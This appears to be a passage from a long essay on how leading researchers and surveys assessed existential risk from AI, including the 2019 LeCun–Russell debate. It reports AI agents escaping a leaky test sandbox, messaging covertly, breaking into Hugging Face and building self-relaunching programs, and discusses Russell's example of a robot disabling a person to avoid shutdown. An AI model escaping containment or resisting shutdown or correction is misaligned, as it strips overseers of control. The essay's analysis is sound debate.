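Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and the weakness of his own systems can't explain how he reacted to it. He understood the argument about misalignment intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He thought the danger deserved attention but would matter only in a distant future. He still thought AI research was on a good path, as long as governments banned autonomous weapons and prevented discrimination. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" from the risk of catastrophe.

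When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed. He realized that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released a few months later, was visibly better at reasoning, probably just because OpenAI had used more computing power and data. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning such systems still lacked, so he could imagine them gaining that ability. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

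He found the change painful. He wrote that most people want to see themselves as good, and that "human nature will lead us towards brushing aside" the thought that their work could be very destructive. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone.

This testimony fits both kinds of explanation. Bengio changed his estimate within months of seeing a better system, as we would expect if he had doubted the danger because machines were so limited. But he had accepted Russell's argument years earlier and carried on as before, which looks more like the effect of a motive. He wanted to think well of his life's work, and Russell had suspected something similar when he wrote about researchers' discomfort with superintelligence. Advocates usually had other motives in mind, but Bengio wanted some regulation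 of AI and, according to TIME, had never been enticed by the higher salaries in industry.

That wish can't have been the whole cause. By 2023 Bengio had put even more years into his work, so he had at least as much reason to protect it, but he changed his mind anyway. Most likely, the risk was easy to ignore while it seemed distant and became much harder to ignore once it seemed closer.

Bengio also described how scientists learn to avoid claims they can't support, a habit separate from self-interest and from the evidence about AI. In 1939, by Leo Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. An AI researcher with Fermi's habit could believe that a catastrophe was possible and still sound dismissive.

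### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio's mentor, had signed the open letter of January 2015 and was not a well-known skeptic, but he too had thought that machines more intelligent than people were far off. When he announced in May 2023 that he had left Google, he said he used to think they were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and that most people had thought the same, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that for years he had considered neural networks inferior to the human brain. His new estimate, which he called tentative, was 5 to 20 years.

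Hinton had a technical reason as well as a general impression of progress. As Bengio summarized it, digital machines that work on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically be superhuman, because they can share what they learn much faster. Many computers can run identical copies of a network, train each copy on different material and then combine the results. People have to use language, and speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that rate, passing on the contents of a network with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

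This reason doesn't depend on how reliable any particular chatbot is, and it would have been just as good in 2015. Since then, networks had become capable enough to make the comparison with brains worth worrying about.

Hinton's departure from Google also shows how a job can affect what a researcher says. In a Twitter post that WRTV (2023) reproduced, he explained that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, though he thought the company had acted very responsibly. Popular Science reported that AI companies' progress had begun to worry him the year before he resigned. His job seems to have limited how freely he spoke about the danger, but there is no sign that it kept him from believing in it.

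Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other." But both were reacting to the same few systems, so their agreement is less independent than it sounds. Two people are also a very small sample, and researchers who change sides are much more likely to write an essay about it than those who keep their views or become less worried.

Some people already working on AI safety also became more worried. Paul Christiano was never a skeptic, but he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, and he had shared the skeptics' expectation that there would be time to correct mistakes. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

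### LeCun and the leaky sandboxes

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Hinton. He knows the technology as well as they do and saw the same progress, but he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

His reasons have changed little. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. According to Park (2026), who covered the event in Korean for iNews24, he also expected AI to improve gradually in many separate areas, so that no all-powerful machine could suddenly appear. He thought developing AI with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft. In the earlier debate, he had also said that nobody knew how to build general intelligence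 and that only extremely careless engineers would leave out obvious safeguards.

He now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. In other fields, he said in Seoul, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up. The exception is large, because mathematics and programming are the skills a machine would need most to help design its successors.

By then there was also some evidence about how capable machines behave. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could find and exploit software flaws. According to the *Halloween 2026* (2026) issue of Ng's newsletter, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs there that relaunched themselves when someone deleted them.

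LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable." He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed." He may well be right about the sandboxes. Human hackers also write programs that restart themselves, so agents in a hacking test could have copied the technique without having anything like a drive to survive.

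But if one of the world's leading AI companies employs careless engineers, his earlier claim that only very careless engineers would build a dangerous machine is much less reassuring. Russell's argument was also about machines that do exactly what people ask but produce a result nobody wanted.

LeCun's business interests changed more than his opinions did. He worked for Facebook in 2014 and had his own company by 2026. Both companies built AI, but loyalty to one employer can't explain a view he held at both. His own company is developing an alternative to today's language models, which gives him a commercial reason to stress their limits, but that doesn't explain why he stressed the limits of AI ten years earlier.

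### Ng, Jordan and Brooks

When Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was making an argument about timing, since overcrowding there would be a real problem if enough people moved. By December 2023 he was making a much stronger claim, telling a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

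It is hard to justify a risk estimate as low as 1 in 10 million by pointing to the unreliability of existing systems. If superintelligence has only a 1% chance of arriving within the century, the total risk is that low only if a superintelligence that arrives has no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Ng would need strong grounds for thinking that such machines would be safe.

In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), Ng listed several incentives for warning about AI risk, such as winning attention, burdening competitors with regulation and persuading investors that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He acknowledged that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and said he preferred to argue about policies on their merits. In March 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respected the honesty of people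 who sincerely feared extinction. That September he told Bloomberg TV that the industry was stoking such fears for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin looked at the wave of social media posts that Ng took for a campaign and found people imitating each other instead of coordinating.

Ng also wrote in his letter that once people have taken a few public steps in one direction, they feel obliged to stay consistent and keep going. He was explaining why some people become more alarmist, but the same pressure applies to a skeptic whom journalists have quoted about Mars for more than ten years, and now to Bengio. Bengio made a similar point in his essay and included himself among the people who should examine their own certainty.

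Michael Jordan complained about hype in 2017 and was still complaining about it in October 2026. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and blamed the July break-in on bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

Jordan also questioned who was giving the warnings. In 2017 Brooks had objected that Hawking and Rees did not work in AI. By 2026 many of the people giving warnings worked at the companies building the most capable systems, and Jordan said that many of these young employees "aren't really engineers" and had never developed real products. He complained that Hinton had never created a company offering real services to real people. These objections came from two different people, so neither man necessarily changed his own standard of expertise.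 But Hinton fails Jordan's standard despite understanding neural networks, so that standard must measure something else.

Jordan also said that Hinton's argument assumes researchers have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon, and he found none of the argument's steps credible. Copies do benefit from sharing knowledge, but Jordan is right that this produces superintelligence only if each copy is already about as capable as a person.

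Brooks has been the most consistent of the doubters. In January 2025 he warned people not to mistake performance for competence in newer machines, the same argument he had made about AI ten years earlier.

Someone who expects capable machines to be easy to control can doubt the risk in good faith even as AI improves, since progress alone need not worry them. Behavior like that of the agents in July is more relevant to that view, and LeCun and Jordan both had an explanation for it that was consistent with their view. They may be right, but they would be more persuasive if they had said in advance what kind of incident would change their minds.

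### The surveys after 2016

Journalists seek out famous converts and holdouts, so their views don't show what most researchers came to think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 that repeated much of the 2016 survey. About one in six of the people contacted replied.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
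| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | About half | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date barely changed in the six years before 2022, then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT appeared. This resembles Bengio's experience. It also matters for Etzioni's 2016 position, which depended heavily on dates. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and in 2023 the forecast date was 24 years away. Anyone still using his cutoff would have had to start taking the subject seriously, although a machine that beats people at every task need not be superintelligent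 in Bostrom's sense.

The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, perhaps mostly because the researchers told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point. Expecting the machines sooner need not change the answer. Suppose someone used to think there was a 30% chance that the machines would exist by 2047 and now thinks there is a 50% chance, but still thinks that 5% of futures with such machines end extremely badly. Their estimate of the chance that the machines exist by 2047 and eventually lead to disaster has risen from 1.5% to 2.5%, but their survey answer is still 5%.

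Opinions can also shift considerably without changing the median. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that the share of respondents who thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The share who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field also rose, from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. But as before, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

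The average chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while money was pouring into the field. This fits the explanation based on interests. But only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% the next year. People who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of disaster, and if they were also more willing to finish a long survey, the 2022 average was too high.

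The 5% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Another team surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2019 and got a median of 2%. In 2023, 47% of respondents asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any future AI advance gave it at least a 10% chance. Among those asked only about cases caused by people losing control of AI, 51% did, although the narrower danger can't be more likely than the broader one. Only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Many of the others probably just picked a small round number, which they could keep giving whatever happened in AI.

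Seniority made little difference to the odds researchers gave in 2023 of an extremely bad outcome from AI. If memories of past AI winters had made people dismissive, older researchers should have given noticeably lower odds. Most respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, yet 55% still thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, so researchers can evidently think the public is worried for the wrong reasons and still consider the danger real.

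### Twelve hundred employees

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that they included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. This counts against the idea that careers silenced concern, because people who work for these companies should then have been the quietest.

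The letter is good evidence against the simplest version of Sinclair's remark, that people can't understand a danger if their pay depends on not understanding it. The signers' pay depended on AI more directly than almost any professor's did in 2015, yet they publicly asked for tools that could one day slow their employers down.

The letter is weaker evidence about whether employees feel free to disagree with their managers. Amodei and other senior executives signed it, so for many employees signing carried little risk. The request was also mild. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed it, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked the US government to help prepare ways of pacing AI development and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Thousands of other employees did not sign, and their reasons are unknown. A researcher who warned about AI risk at Facebook or Baidu in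 2015 would have been contradicting the company's head of AI research, who was publicly dismissing the danger.

Blunter statements followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who led a safety research team there, publicly backed him. Coxon, like Hinton, left before speaking out, but Hubinger still worked at the company. Jordan was unimpressed by such resignations, because people who leave keep the stock options they already have. That reduces the sacrifice, but the options would lose much of their value if governments heeded the warning and stopped the companies from building more powerful AI.

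## How much did the two sides disagree?

Some people at the time thought there was hardly a dispute. When Scott Alexander published his list of worried AI researchers on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, he was afraid it would suggest a field split between "believers" and "skeptics," which was not his impression. In articles about the skeptics, he kept reading that machines were nowhere near human-level intelligence and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. Alexander agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

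He also thought that, in practice, both camps wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the early parts of the problem while everyone else stayed calm.

### Alexander's evidence

His best example was LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal skeptic. LeCun had said that runaway AI was "so far out that we can write science fiction about it." But when an interviewer asked him to clarify, he said that people should design precautions and set guidelines even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant. He wanted panels for AI similar to the bioethics panels that had existed before genetic engineering was in wide use. Like Bengio, he thought there was plenty of time.

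Headlines presented Horvitz, the head of Microsoft Research, as reassuring about AI, but he shared some of the advocates' concerns. In an NPR interview that Alexander quotes, he doubted that an automated receptionist could ever lead to something that takes over the world. The reporter summarized his view as a kite not evolving into a 747 on its own. Horvitz also had "mixed feelings" about the Singularity, and he and his colleagues had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if such scenarios were unlikely. Alexander found this almost identical to the position of many zealous advocates.

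Both concessions were genuine, but Alexander chose the examples, and Brooks would have been much harder to reconcile with Alexander's claim of agreement. Alexander was writing as an advocate who wanted AI risk to look respectable, and he thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for helping with the post. Two days later the institute published Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), which endorsed Alexander's reading and concluded that researchers agree "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good."

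Alexander's description of the common ground is also vague about how much early research people wanted. Someone who would fund two researchers and someone who would fund two thousand both favor early research. One reader thanked him for the post but wanted more than a few smart people working on the problem, adding, "Call me an AI risk fanatic." In the 2016 survey, most machine-learning researchers thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important but ranked work on it below other work, so people could agree in principle and still disagree greatly about priorities.

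### Four questions

The dispute is easier to judge when divided into four questions.

| Question | Advocates | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible? | Yes | Walsh expected it; Bengio thought there might be a "wall"; a quarter of the AAAI Fellows Etzioni surveyed said it would never come |
| When might it come? | Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s; Bostrom expected it later than most researchers did | Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years; Brooks saw nothing to fear for centuries |
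| Would it resist control by default? | Yes, if it pursues a fixed objective | No, according to LeCun, unless engineers build in the drive to do so |
| Can people do useful safety work beforehand? | Yes, and it may take decades | LeCun favored guidelines and ethics panels but doubted that much else was possible yet |

Few of the best-known skeptics flatly denied that superintelligence was possible. Opposition on that question came mostly from less famous people, such as the journalist Kelly, who objected that intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

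The two camps disagreed less about when human-level AI would arrive than the headlines suggested. Alexander looked at a collection of AI predictions assembled by Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom, and saw no general tendency for worried people to give earlier dates. Armstrong himself gave the latest date in the collection. McAllester, who was worried, liked AI pioneer John McCarthy's answer that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years.

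People who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about when to start work on its risks. Russell argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on stopping it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take. He also thought Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was misleading, since nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies and universities were spending heavily to make machines more capable. In his version, people are already planning the move to Mars but haven't considered what they will breathe.

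These are good answers to the objection that superintelligence is far off. But LeCun doubted that researchers knew anything about future AI comparable to what astronomers know about asteroids, including roughly how to deflect one. In 2019 he said that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an intelligent autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels."

Russell replied that the worry applies to any machine that optimizes a fixed objective, whatever method it uses, and that nearly all existing AI did this. Researchers could therefore start immediately on a different kind of machine, one that is uncertain about what people want and leaves alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear. This proposal was specific enough to work on, so LeCun was too pessimistic. But LeCun was right that early work might not suit the machines people eventually built, which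 is a reason to spend less on it, though not to postpone it entirely.

### Would a machine protect itself?

The sharpest disagreement was over whether a capable machine would resist control. LeCun often said that AI would have no self-preservation instinct, jealousy or similar "emotions" unless people built them in. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argues that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which AI never had to do, and that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate.

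Russell thought this missed the point, because a machine can have a reason to survive without having a survival instinct. In his example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and nothing else affects its reward. A person nearby has a probability *p* of switching it off before it succeeds, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore the best plan whenever *p* is greater than zero, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death.

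Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that people fear desire in machines, not intelligence, and asks whether a machine can want anything. Russell's example of a chess program applies whether or not a machine can. The program has no feelings about its king, but it defends the king because losing the king means losing the game.

Russell also answered Brooks's claim that a program couldn't subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. He argued that if the machine's best plan hurts people, its goal must leave out something they value, so the machine has no reason to count the damage even if it fully understands it. Better understanding doesn't change the machine's goal, just as becoming a better driver doesn't make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

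The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to Russell's book in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), writing that discussions of superhuman AI were "plagued by flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence."

Russell's answer refutes Brooks's claim that an intelligent machine could not knowingly do harm, but it doesn't show that people would build one that does. Brooks could still argue that engineers who got a program to understand people that well would also get it to do what they meant.

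### The 2019 debate

LeCun and Russell argued about this directly in the fall of 2019, after LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun was annoyed that Russell had told Vanity Fair that people had explained the coffee argument to LeCun "in very simple terms." He said he understood the argument and gave his usual answer that only very careless engineers would give a superintelligent machine "moronic objectives with no safeguards."

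He listed several defenses. A robot that has delivered the coffee no longer has any reason to stay on. Engineers can include safeguards in the objective and add more when something goes wrong. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also argued that a second machine designed only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

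Safeguards do work in Russell's example. If the robot loses *c* for disabling the person, pressing the button gives it 1 − *c*. Leaving the button alone gives it 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of being switched off, so pressing is worse whenever *c* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 1%, a penalty of 0.05 is more than enough.

Zador accidentally showed a problem with penalizing a robot for specific harms. He argued that killing people was an unlikely solution because an all-powerful robot could choose from countless others, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off. A robot penalized only for disabling people would still choose the force field, so engineers would have to penalize that too, along with every other way of staying on. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many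 such caveats to write into an objective one by one.

LeCun didn't think engineers needed a complete list, because they could correct the objective as problems appeared. For example, his employer, Facebook, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and about two years earlier it had also stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this example supported his own argument, because competent engineers had still given the software the wrong objective, and it reached billions of people even though it wasn't very intelligent. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

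LeCun and Russell were both right about Facebook, but its software could not resist being corrected. A more capable machine might resist, for the same reason that the coffee robot disables the person. If engineers replaced the machine's objective, it would do worse at its current one, so it would have a reason to stop them. LeCun wrote that he and Russell perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally creating powerful machines with bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives." Russell's argument offers an explanation of how an objective could become un-modifiable.

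Using a second AI system to guard the first has a similar weakness, because the guard needs an objective too. LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one program generates images and the discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the generator settles on a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. A guard that can't keep up with the system it monitors could fail in the same way.

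By the end, the participants had more common ground than their tone suggested:

- LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, that designing good ones is hard, and that there would be mistakes. He also accepted that machines could have instrumental subgoals, though he thought these were much weaker than built-in drives.
- Zador agreed that aligning machines with human values was important and unsolved. He still thought that killer robots distracted people from more serious issues.
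- Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have more control over a machine's objectives than over each other's. But he could not rule out a future AI that foiled their attempts to make it safe, and he thought it was not too early to work on the problem.
- Russell conceded the least. He described his result as a fact about the example "as I defined it," and he acknowledged that Facebook had been able to correct its mistake.

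LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals are weak, citing orangutans, which are intelligent but don't try to dominate others. This is some evidence against a general drive for power, but an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others. Orangutans also protect their own lives, so the example isn't evidence against a drive for self-preservation.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not willing to risk humanity's existence on the remaining 0.1%. If so, the two sides disagreed more about how much risk is acceptable than about the machines themselves. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so even someone who accepted Bengio's figure would have good reason to spend heavily on reducing the risk. But Bengio made up the figure to illustrate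 his point, and LeCun never gave one of his own.

Nobody seems to have changed sides during the debate. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* found that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and that few minds had changed much, although its author often agreed with Russell and Bengio. Bengio later moved closer to Russell. In February 2026 he told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

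### Time to learn from failures

LeCun's plan to correct AI as problems appear depends on how quickly AI improves. He compared AI to early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts. Engineers made both much safer by studying accidents. They could do that because each accident killed only a few people and left everyone else free to redesign the machine.

Two researchers can agree about when human-level AI will arrive and still have good reason to disagree about what to do today. Suppose both expect it in 2060, but one thinks machines will take another 20 years to become much more capable than people, and the other thinks they will take six months. If engineers need two years to discover, understand and fix a serious fault, the first researcher can expect about ten rounds of correction before the machines are too powerful to control. The second can expect none, and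 so has to solve the problem before 2060.

Alexander thought the main remaining difference between the camps was whether the problem could safely be left until it arrived. Some people thought it could. Others feared a "hard takeoff," in which events move out of control so quickly that only work done beforehand can help. He suspected that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject did not understand this idea. That was probably unfair to some of them, since Walsh understood runaway growth well enough to publish six arguments against it.

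Not every advocate expected a sudden jump. McAllester thought that the early stages of general AI would be safe and would provide "an excellent test bed" for methods of controlling later machines. Brooks held a similar view, that people would meet grumpy machines long before murderous ones, but he took it as a reason not to worry rather than a reason to experiment.

Bengio argued at the end of the 2019 debate that slow progress helps only if the early failures are visible and people respond to them. As machines and organizations become more powerful, they can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives, and each mistake does more harm. He worried that this would leave little time or warning. Companies might also ignore a warning if acting on it would cost them money. Gradual progress would therefore make LeCun's approach possible but wouldn't guarantee that anyone used it.

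### Eleven concerned people and eleven skeptics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, later tested whether long discussion could bring the two sides closer to agreement. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts from an earlier tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

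The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material, argued in an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's views. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

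| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before discussion | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after discussion | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of people before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
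| Year by which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The discussion had little effect. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100 but disagreed about what would happen next. The skeptics expected that some important jobs would still require people for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also doubted that machines would often develop goals that led them to kill people, and pointed out that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group thought a machine wouldn't need robots because it could get people to act for it, and that a wide range of goals could lead to human extinction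 as a side effect.

They also reasoned differently about long chains of events. A skeptic would list the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities, and get a small chance of disaster. A concerned participant would do the same with the things that had to go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. Multiplying many probabilities makes either outcome look unlikely, so the arithmetic can't show which list to use. The skeptics thought the burden of proof was on anyone who predicted the end of a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was on anyone who expected people to survive alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

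The best question Rosenberg and colleagues found for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median skeptic put the chance at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. A positive answer would raise the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. Even so, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

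Someone with a very low estimate of a risk can't consistently expect new evidence to change it much. If they put the risk at 0.1%, they can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The skeptics' small changes are therefore not by themselves a sign of stubbornness.

Their 1% forecast for the METR question now looks too low. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 doesn't settle the question, because an evaluator must conclude that AI can do all three things, but the break-in came much closer to that than a 1% forecast would suggest. The institute's earlier tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, earlier than both groups expected, though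 the experts were closer.

### Doubt without ignorance or a career in AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* is evidence that ignorance does not fully explain doubt about AI risk. After two months, the skeptics could describe most of the concerned group's arguments well, but they still put the risk more than 100 times lower than that group did. Field's survey had linked doubt with unfamiliarity, but its respondents had only a few minutes with a short reading. A reader of the paper did notice that the skeptics' summary left out an important argument, the concerned group's first point that survival requires many things to go right.

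The superforecasters' work did not generally depend on AI, so fear for their careers in the field probably doesn't explain their doubt. Another reader argued that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas safety researchers, if they are right, may be among the most important people in history. But the superforecasters had reputations for good judgment to protect, and people can become attached to an opinion without earning anything from it. Rosenberg and colleagues listed motivated thinking among the possible reasons why extensive discussion had changed so little.

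Group loyalty is harder to rule out. The researchers asked what would happen if several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The concerned group would have become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts, partly because their forecasts were already so low. But Rosenberg and colleagues also concluded that the two groups largely did not trust each other's analysis.

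The superforecasters' doubt also complicates the explanation given by the skeptics of 2014–2017, who had attributed their own doubt to their experience of building AI systems. Most of the superforecasters had no such experience. They seem to have reached a similar conclusion because they generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly. An AI researcher could also have thought this way before building any AI systems.

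None of this shows directly what LeCun or Brooks thought in 2015. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, not as a sample of AI researchers, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided the field was. They also met in 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, when it was much easier to imagine machines more capable than people.

Some of the skeptics came close to the agreement Alexander had described eight years earlier. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die just as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high."
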